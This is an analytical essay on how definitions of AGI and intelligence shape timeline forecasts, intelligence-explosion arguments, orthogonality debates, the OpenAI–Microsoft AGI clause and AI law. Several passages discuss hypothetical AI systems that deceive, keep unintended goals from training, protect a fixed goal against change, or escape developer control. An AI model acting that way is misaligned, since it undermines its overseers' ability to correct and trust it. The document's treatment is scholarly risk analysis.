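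*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

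The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Earlier rounds of the survey had similar gaps:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which puts it 122 years after the survey.)

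The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should not be much later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap but suggest several. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations first considered four examples, including surgeons and truck drivers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may also have thought more about physical work, or included the time needed for adoption despite the instructions. The definition may therefore account for only part of the 69 years.

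The same survey also shows a wording effect unrelated to the definition. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each event. The other half gave the chance of each event within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The results also depend on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves.

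*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) gives a cleaner example of how a definition affects a forecast. It surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and a 50% chance that within 50 years it could automate 99% of them. The later date makes sense because automating 99% of tasks is harder, but a journalist could report either date as the arrival of AGI.

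Vastola describes an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec that helps explain why the last few percent take so long. Human abilities form a landscape, with the abilities hardest for machines on the highest ground, and AI progress is a flood that began in the lowlands of arithmetic and record-keeping. The date of AGI depends entirely on the highest peak if AGI means that machines can do every task, but the highest peaks do not matter if it means 90% of tasks.

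A fourth round in 2024 covered 1,580 researchers, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises their expectations as "sooner than we thought".

### Forecasting questions about AGI

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive. The weaker one requires a system to hold a convincing text conversation, do well on a school mathematics test and learn an old video game, among other things. The stronger one also requires it to assemble a model car from instructions and pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The judges in this test ask difficult questions and can send images and audio as well as text, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the site Manifold.

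Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) were both still open in mid-2026. The median forecast was then September 2027 for the weaker definition and November 2030 for the stronger one, so the choice of definition moves the date by about three years. When fewer people had taken part, the medians were earlier, at December 2026 and April 2030. A median tends to move later as time passes without the event, but the criteria may also be partly responsible for the shift. A capable model can fail a Turing test because it answers too well or admits that it is an AI.

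Some people think even the stronger definition is too easy to meet. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself could meet it. Traders put the chance that the definition would prove too weak at 76%, but very few people traded.

A question about what a company will claim is easier to settle. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the answer was no. But this only settles what OpenAI said about the model. The State of AI Report for 2026 includes the two-word prediction "AGI 2027" beside more specific ones, such as that an autonomous AI team will do better research than a human-led team with equal time and computing power. Specific predictions can be hard to score too. The report's compilers counted two of their ten predictions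 from a year earlier as hits, three as misses and five as partly right.

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 is more detailed. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that this AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person doing digital work, and reason through complex tasks for days or weeks. To check the forecast, someone would still have to decide which disciplines to test and how.

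The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the most exact definitions. An AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the survey, held in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, while superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, expected it by 2047.

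The 2050 date applies only if the event happens before 2100. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would omit that condition.

Definitions cannot explain the largest disagreement between recent forecasts. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance of AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The other forecast only required AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional, so if the definitions were responsible, it should have been the earlier one, but it was later. The two groups mostly disagree about how fast AI is improving. Lifland and colleagues also had six more months of evidence, which had made their forecasts earlier.

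### Progress without a definition

Vastola reports an analogy with flight from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. The Wright brothers began with gliders, moved on to powered flights of tens and then hundreds of feet, and by 1905 could fly tens of miles. Sceptics could object that the machines were clumsy and had none of a bird's control, but about a decade later aeroplanes played a major part in a world war. Vastola accepts the argument but thinks a working definition still helps people decide what they are looking for.

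The analogy shows that people can recognise progress without a definition, but it does not supply a date. People first flew in a balloon in 1783, in a powered aeroplane in 1903 and non-stop across the Atlantic in 1919. Someone in 1780 forecasting the arrival of human flight would have had to say which of these counted. If they had chosen the Atlantic crossing, they could have ignored the argument about whether a balloon really flies. Similarly, a forecaster needs a description of an event but not necessarily a definition of intelligence.

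A clear description does not make a forecast accurate. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, and mathematicians know exactly what would count as a solution. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to solve such a problem in 27 years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median answer in the 2024 round was about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

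Forecasters also expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 33% on a set of difficult programming problems by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version soon after the survey closed. Everyone agreed on what they were forecasting, so these errors came from underestimating the speed of progress.

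A good forecast of benchmark scores also does not settle when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected machines to match humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree about whether those scores will lead to automated research or only to better test results.

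The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has the same limitation. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that November, above the trend. If the highest score rose 14 points a year from there, it would reach 188 in November 2027.

No value on the index marks AGI. Suppose one forecaster thinks that a model could replace a company's AI researchers at 181 points, and another thinks it would need 230:

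| Threshold | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 230 | 4 years | 2 years |

The choice of threshold makes more difference than doubling the rate of progress, and the index cannot determine which forecaster is right.

Lifland and colleagues deal with this by naming an event and estimating how the index relates to it. Their main event is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They estimate how much AI research speeds up with each point on the index, and extrapolate how that speedup will grow. This gives a date of December 2027 if staff reports of how much AI helps them are accurate, or July 2027 if all the meaningful automation began within the past year.

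They also extrapolated other trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. These simple extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. A fuller model, which accounts for automation speeding up further research, gave a median as early as February 2027 in one version. These dates span far less time than the 69-year gap in the survey, but one group chose all the methods, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

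Forecasters can also track AI's economic effects. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, from a forecasting group, discusses the question of when world energy use will first exceed 130% of its level in any earlier year. Forecasters could settle this question without defining intelligence, but the economic effect would probably come later than the abilities that caused it.

Forecasters can also reach different conclusions depending on which economic measure they use. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Yet AI had produced no large effect on total output or employment. A forecaster who followed revenue would conclude that AI was ahead of schedule, while one who followed employment might see little change.

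### Whether an intelligence explosion needs one scale

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers in the 2023 survey were divided on this argument. The median respondent rated a version of it about as likely to be right as wrong, but gave only a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of machines being able to do every task.

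The argument seems to require a single scale on which each machine ranks above the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers set it out in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) with three premises, each of which assumes that nothing such as a war or a ban intervenes:

1. People will build AI as intelligent as a human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
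3. Soon after that there will be AI far more intelligent than any human.

The first premise does not require a general scale of intelligence, because an explosion could begin with a system that designs AI as well as people do, even if it could not run a shop or comfort a child.

The second premise requires only that AI systems can be ranked by how well they design AI, without measuring how much better one is than another. Chalmers argues that people will probably build human-level AI by a method they can extend, so extending it should produce something better. Developers have improved language models in this way, by using more computing power and data.

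The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 73 generations the newest system is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the systems never get more than about 21% above the starting level. The outcome depends on the size of the gains, so ranking systems by intelligence is no longer enough.

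Describing a gain as "10%" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, which neither IQ nor the Epoch index has. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 16% higher than GPT-5's 150. But if Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same test results would have given Fable 5.2 a score of 74, 48% higher than GPT-5's.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a related objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Computing power has grown exponentially, but that is not the same as growth in intelligence. In games such as chess, exponential increases in computing power have brought only roughly linear gains in playing strength. If playing strength is a fair measure of intelligence, intelligence has grown far more slowly than computing power.

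A defender can reply that chess ratings understate the gains. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program gains 100 points each time its computing power doubles. Ten doublings raise its rating from 2,000 to 3,000, which looks like a 50% improvement, but its odds against any fixed opponent improve 316-fold, because the odds grow exponentially as the rating grows linearly. Thorstad's objection therefore does not show that growth must be slow, but it does mean that anyone who predicts explosive growth must say what is growing and in what unit.

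Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, answers a different objection, that the explosion argument treats intelligence as a single essence. He replies that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and almost any other test of strength. There may be no answer to whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since each could win at something. "Strength" is still a useful word because the different kinds of strength usually go together. Alexander compares the 0.76 correlation between grip strength in people's two hands with the 0.72 correlation between verbal and math scores on the SAT admissions test.

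He illustrates an intelligence explosion with a box of steroids that only a very strong person can open. Anyone who opens it can take the steroids and become even stronger. Nobody needs a precise theory of strength to understand this. He considers writing a real example, because it let people record what they knew and so become more capable. He claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

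Alexander's correlations come from humans, so they only weakly support a claim about machines. People all have much the same kind of brain, whereas developers can give an AI system one ability and leave out another. A critic of his essay gave the example of GPT-4, which might pass a bar exam but lacked the long-term memory needed to represent a client over several meetings. The critic also thought it made little sense to ask whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car was more intelligent.

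Separable abilities can also stop an intelligence explosion. A model that gets better at programming may not get better at choosing experiments. Suppose AI research takes 100 days, half spent on programming and half on planning and running experiments. If AI makes programming ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the work takes 55 days, so research is about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant programming would only make it twice as fast.

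However, this objection applies only to uneven improvement. If each generation improves all the abilities needed to build the next, an explosion can continue whether or not anyone combines those abilities into one score. Chalmers himself gives a version of the argument that does not assume general intelligence. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, and AI research is the obvious candidate. An ability amplifies itself if gains in it bring proportionate gains in the ability to create systems with more of it.

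Forecasts depend more on how abilities correlate than on how intelligence is defined. Systems that became extremely good at AI research might not become extremely good at medicine or diplomacy, because those abilities may not improve together. In that case, there could be an explosion in AI research without one in intelligence as most people understand it.

This version also allows a better unit, time, which has a true zero. Suppose AI systems take 12 months to double the speed of AI research, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then take less than 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months in total, so progress would be explosive until something such as a physical limit on computing stopped it. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last, ten of them would take about 26 years.

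METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has tried to estimate this kind of speed-up. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress in autumn 2026 was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is evidence that AI already speeds up its own development, but a single estimate cannot show whether the next doubling will take more or less time than the last.

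## Whether the definition matters for safety

Forecasters can avoid defining intelligence by describing the event they are predicting. Similarly, some AI safety researchers propose referring to capabilities instead of intelligence when discussing catastrophic risks. For example, "superintelligence" would become "superhuman capabilities".

### Capabilities instead of intelligence

A system that can shut down a power grid is dangerous whether or not it understands anything. One reason for the change from "intelligence" to "capabilities" is that many people associate intelligence with consciousness or real understanding, and conclude that a machine without these cannot be dangerous. Others dismiss the warnings because intelligence has no agreed definition. Speaking of capabilities also avoids an argument about whose talents count as intelligence. A poet may be as intelligent as a nuclear physicist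 without having the physicist's ability to destroy a city.

The basic warning about AI is that companies are on course to build systems capable at nearly everything, and that such systems could outcompete or overpower people. Neither claim needs the word "intelligence". Researchers can investigate both by testing particular abilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or follow a plan for a week.

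Under the new wording, the danger comes from a capability such as deception, so why would anyone build a system that has it? Defenders of the proposal answer that several companies are openly trying to build systems that are good at everything, and that useful abilities can bring dangerous ones with them. A program that becomes good at chess may learn to use feints, even if nobody set out to teach it to deceive. A model that can tell what a reader believes can use that skill to explain something clearly or to mislead the reader.

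Generality matters for safety because the danger depends on which capabilities occur together. Epoch AI's two explanations for correlated benchmark scores have different consequences for safety. If one underlying ability drives success at many tasks, developers may be unable to remove a model's skill at manipulation without weakening much else. If the scores correlate only because developers work on every skill separately, they could leave manipulation out. The correlations alone don't show which explanation is right, so developers would have to try removing a capability and measure what else the model loses.

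### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Some philosophers think that the vagueness of "intelligence" hides a mistake in the main argument that AI could cause human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
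3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. The usual illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

An argument fails if a word changes meaning halfway through. Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it does not follow that no feather is dark, because "light" refers first to weight and then to color. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" changes meaning in the same way.

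In the first premise, "intelligence" means general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than people do in nearly every domain they care about, which presumably includes ethics. In the second premise, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense, but the conclusion does not follow because the two senses differ. They add that general intelligence may include instrumental intelligence, but the argument would still fail because the second premise would hold only for the instrumental part.

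They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises refer to general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, so a machine that surpassed people in every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. The program AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think about its electricity supply, its opponents and the rest of the world. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think about all this would stop before considering its own goals. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a much improved AlphaGo could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things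 are more important than me winning at Go".

Müller and Cannon accept that a system with only instrumental intelligence could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but points out that it would need some standard for judging them. If the paperclip machine considered switching to the protection of ecosystems, it would evaluate both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, because making paperclips would still be its goal while it was deciding. It would usually find that keeping its present goal leads to more.

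There are exceptions. A more powerful AI system might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the new goal, and offer 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A superintelligent Go program could consider the statements that killing everyone is bad and that the moon is made of green cheese. It would reject the statement about the moon as false, and would also reject the one about killing as false if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go". If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", the program could agree and still go ahead, because its only goal is to win at Go.

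This reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them makes the agent act on them. Häggström is sceptical but does not rule this out. He also admits that his reply is partly circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

The possibility that moral truths would prevent a catastrophe reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If the risk were otherwise 20%, a one in four chance of prevention would lower it to 15%. Objective morality also might not protect people. Bostrom considers the possibility that pleasure is the only good. A moral superintelligence would then have reason to turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which people would keep the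 Milky Way and the superintelligence could convert the rest.

Others appeal to experience with people. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) discusses the view that moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other. As support for this view, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Dung still rejects the view that a superintelligence must have good goals. Aaronson's observation is also weak evidence about machines, because scientists have emotions and grew up among other people, and a machine might lack both the emotions and the upbringing.

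### One definition for both premises

Legg and Hutter's informal definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", seems able to support both premises. If the environments include laboratories, markets and negotiations with people, a system that far surpassed humans could be very hard to control, as the first premise requires. The definition does not restrict the goals, so it also fits the second premise.

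Müller and Cannon's objection depends on treating a wide choice of means and an inclination to revise one's final goal as the same kind of breadth, but a system can have the first without the second. In their own example, they compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But even the general uses all her flexibility to serve a goal that someone else set, and does not ask whether her side deserves to win.

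Häggström therefore has the stronger argument about validity. However, a definition that makes the orthogonality thesis easy to accept also makes it less informative. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that defining intelligence as the ability to complete a wide range of tasks already assumes that intelligence is separable from goals. The definition cannot show which goals real systems will have.

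*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that defenders of the orthogonality thesis also equivocate, because they show that a hostile superintelligence is possible in theory and then write as if they had shown that one is likely. Whether it is likely depends on how developers train their systems, and on whether those systems end up with anything like the single fixed goal that the paperclip machine is assumed to have and therefore protects.

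Häggström describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A machine's goals might change over time and then settle. Under the orthogonality thesis they could settle almost anywhere, while under a compelling objective morality they could settle in only one place. If there were instead a limited number of places, developers would need to find out which are good for people and start the machine close enough to one of them.

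### A machine that misreads people

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell disagreed about the meaning of "intelligent" in a podcast debate on whether the quest for true AI is an existential risk. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, she said, so nobody should call its intelligence superhuman. Russell answered that powerful systems could pursue good or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down in advance everything people care about.

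Russell used "intelligent" to describe machines that can flexibly influence the future, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to helpful. Both uses are reasonable English. Many people would hesitate to call a company intelligent if it pursued one short-sighted goal very effectively, but would use the word for a dog that responds to its owner's moods. But if Mitchell's machine used up all the energy in the universe, the harm would be the same whether or not we called the machine intelligent.

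Mitchell also argues that a machine able to outwit governments would need to understand people very well, so it would be unlikely to misread a simple request. That makes disasters caused by pure misunderstanding less likely as systems improve.

A machine that understands what people want would not necessarily do it. A con artist understands his victims well and still cheats them. A reader's comment on the account of the debate compares such a machine to someone who learns that their parents hoped they would want something different but still follows their own wishes. A model could likewise interpret every instruction correctly and keep a goal from its training that its developers never intended.

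Calling a system "intelligent" can also make people trust it too much. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a machine that performs better will also be safer and more moral. A hospital that made this assumption might buy the model with the highest test scores and skip its own safety checks.

### Realists, pluralists and kinds of danger

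Oldenburg and colleagues argue that people's ideas about intelligence shape which dangers they take seriously. If intelligence is one capacity, as realists believe, a machine that keeps improving at it will eventually surpass people at everything. The main danger would then be a superintelligent agent with its own goals, and researchers should look for general solutions such as scalable oversight, which includes using trusted AI systems to help supervise more capable ones. This works only if the methods that keep the weaker systems safe still work on the stronger ones.

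Pluralists believe there are several kinds of intelligence, so they expect several kinds of danger. Oldenburg and colleagues mention biased software in criminal justice, job losses and misinformation. On this view, hospitals, schools and self-driving cars each need their own safety measures.

Yann LeCun fits this pattern, since he denies that general intelligence exists and dismisses fears of an AI takeover. Häggström is an exception, because he calls intelligence "a multidimensional phenomenon" yet puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%. Müller and Cannon are a different kind of exception. They take the prospect of a generally superintelligent machine seriously, but they doubt the usual argument because a machine with general intelligence could reconsider its goals.

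Neither view of intelligence logically requires a particular view of risk. A program that was brilliant at designing viruses but could do nothing else could help someone kill millions of people, and a pluralist has as much reason as a realist to find this alarming. A realist can also believe that biased court software is the most urgent problem today.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers worry about both kinds of danger. A more serious weakness is that their eight signs of whether someone is a realist or a pluralist include which AI risks the person focuses on. Anyone who uses all eight will find that realists worry more about superintelligence, partly because that worry helped to classify them as realists. A fair test would classify researchers by the other seven signs and then ask them about risk.

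Their thesis is more useful as a question about safety methods. Developers who train a model to refuse to help with fraud in ordinary conversation can test whether it also refuses when it controls a web browser, or when the request is in another language. General solutions are promising if it does; otherwise, each use needs separate work. Neither view of intelligence is enough to predict the result, because a model's abilities might carry over to new settings when its good behaviour does not.

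### Values in definitions of AGI

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that every definition of AGI depends on someone's view of what is worth doing. They call intelligence a thick concept, meaning one that describes and evaluates at the same time. Health is another example. They discuss several definitions and tests that make different choices:

| Definition or test | What the system must do | What it leaves out |
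|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unpaid work, such as caring for a relative |
| Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" | Turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months | Anything that does not make money |
| Steve Wozniak's coffee test | Enter an average American home and make coffee | Most office work |
| *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues | Perform well on a range of non-physical tasks | Physical work |

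Even definitions that aim to be neutral involve value judgements. Morris and colleagues set out to provide a common language for comparing models. But they exclude physical tasks without explaining why, although these are no harder to test than mental ones. They also want to include things people value for reasons other than money, even when these are harder to measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept value judgements but want people to make them openly. They also want the public to take part, because a few large companies now have most of the influence.

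The choice of a test can depend on values even though its result is factual. People choose what counts as good health, but that choice doesn't change a blood pressure reading. Likewise, choosing the coffee test doesn't change whether a machine makes the coffee.

The choice of definition matters for safety if people treat AGI as the point at which danger begins. OpenAI's definition concerns paid work, so a system could help someone make a biological weapon long before it met the definition. In that case, a government that waited for AGI before acting would be too late.

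### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, the definition of AGI had direct financial consequences because, under a contract, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for this purpose, since lawyers could argue for years about what "most economically valuable work" includes.

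In December 2024, The Information reported that an agreement from the previous year used a more exact test. The companies would recognise AGI only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they are a poor measure of general ability. A specialised advertising system might earn that much, and fierce competition could prevent a far more general system from doing so.

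OpenAI (2025) announced another method in October of that year, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Until that verification, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would retain its exclusive rights. Other terms no longer depended on whether AGI had been achieved. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran until 2032 and included models developed after AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before any declaration, limits on computing power would apply. OpenAI could also release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria.

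The panel would still have needed a definition, and the two companies had opposite interests in how strict it was. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $4 billion a year until the panel agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI would then have paid Microsoft another $4 billion for each year spent arguing over the definition. An announcement of AGI under such a contract would have been a poor safety warning, because nobody could have been sure whether progress or money had prompted it.

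The companies removed this problem on 27 April 2026 by relying on fixed dates and a payment cap instead of a definition of AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. OpenAI may also offer all its products through any cloud provider, though Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead.

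### Laws that avoid the word

Lawmakers have also regulated AI without defining intelligence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A chess program and a chatbot can both fit this definition, and the Act does not require regulators to judge which is more intelligent.

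Oldenburg and colleagues present the Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it sorts risks by how people use a system. Software that screens job applicants, for instance, faces stricter rules than a spam filter. But the Act also regulates general-purpose models, which it defines as those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These rules apply however customers use the model, which is closer to the regulation that Oldenburg and colleagues associate with realists.

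The strictest of these rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can estimate the number with a common rule of thumb:

calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10^24 calculations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would take about 1.08 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

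A developer can work out how much computing power a model will need before training begins, which is impossible with a score for intelligence. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that needed 3 × 10^25 calculations today would need only 7.5 × 10^24 in two years, which is below the threshold. The Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission add models below the threshold to the group, and letting developers of models above it argue that theirs do not belong.

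California's 2025 law on frontier AI models covers models designed for general use whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure. It also names dangers developers have to consider, including expert-level help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the developer's control. A danger counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A tester can check whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon without deciding whether it is intelligent.

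If the rules for powerful models cover only general ones, they exclude a chess program, however much computing power its training used. They could also exclude a specialised program for designing viruses, and such a program might need far less computing power than a chatbot.
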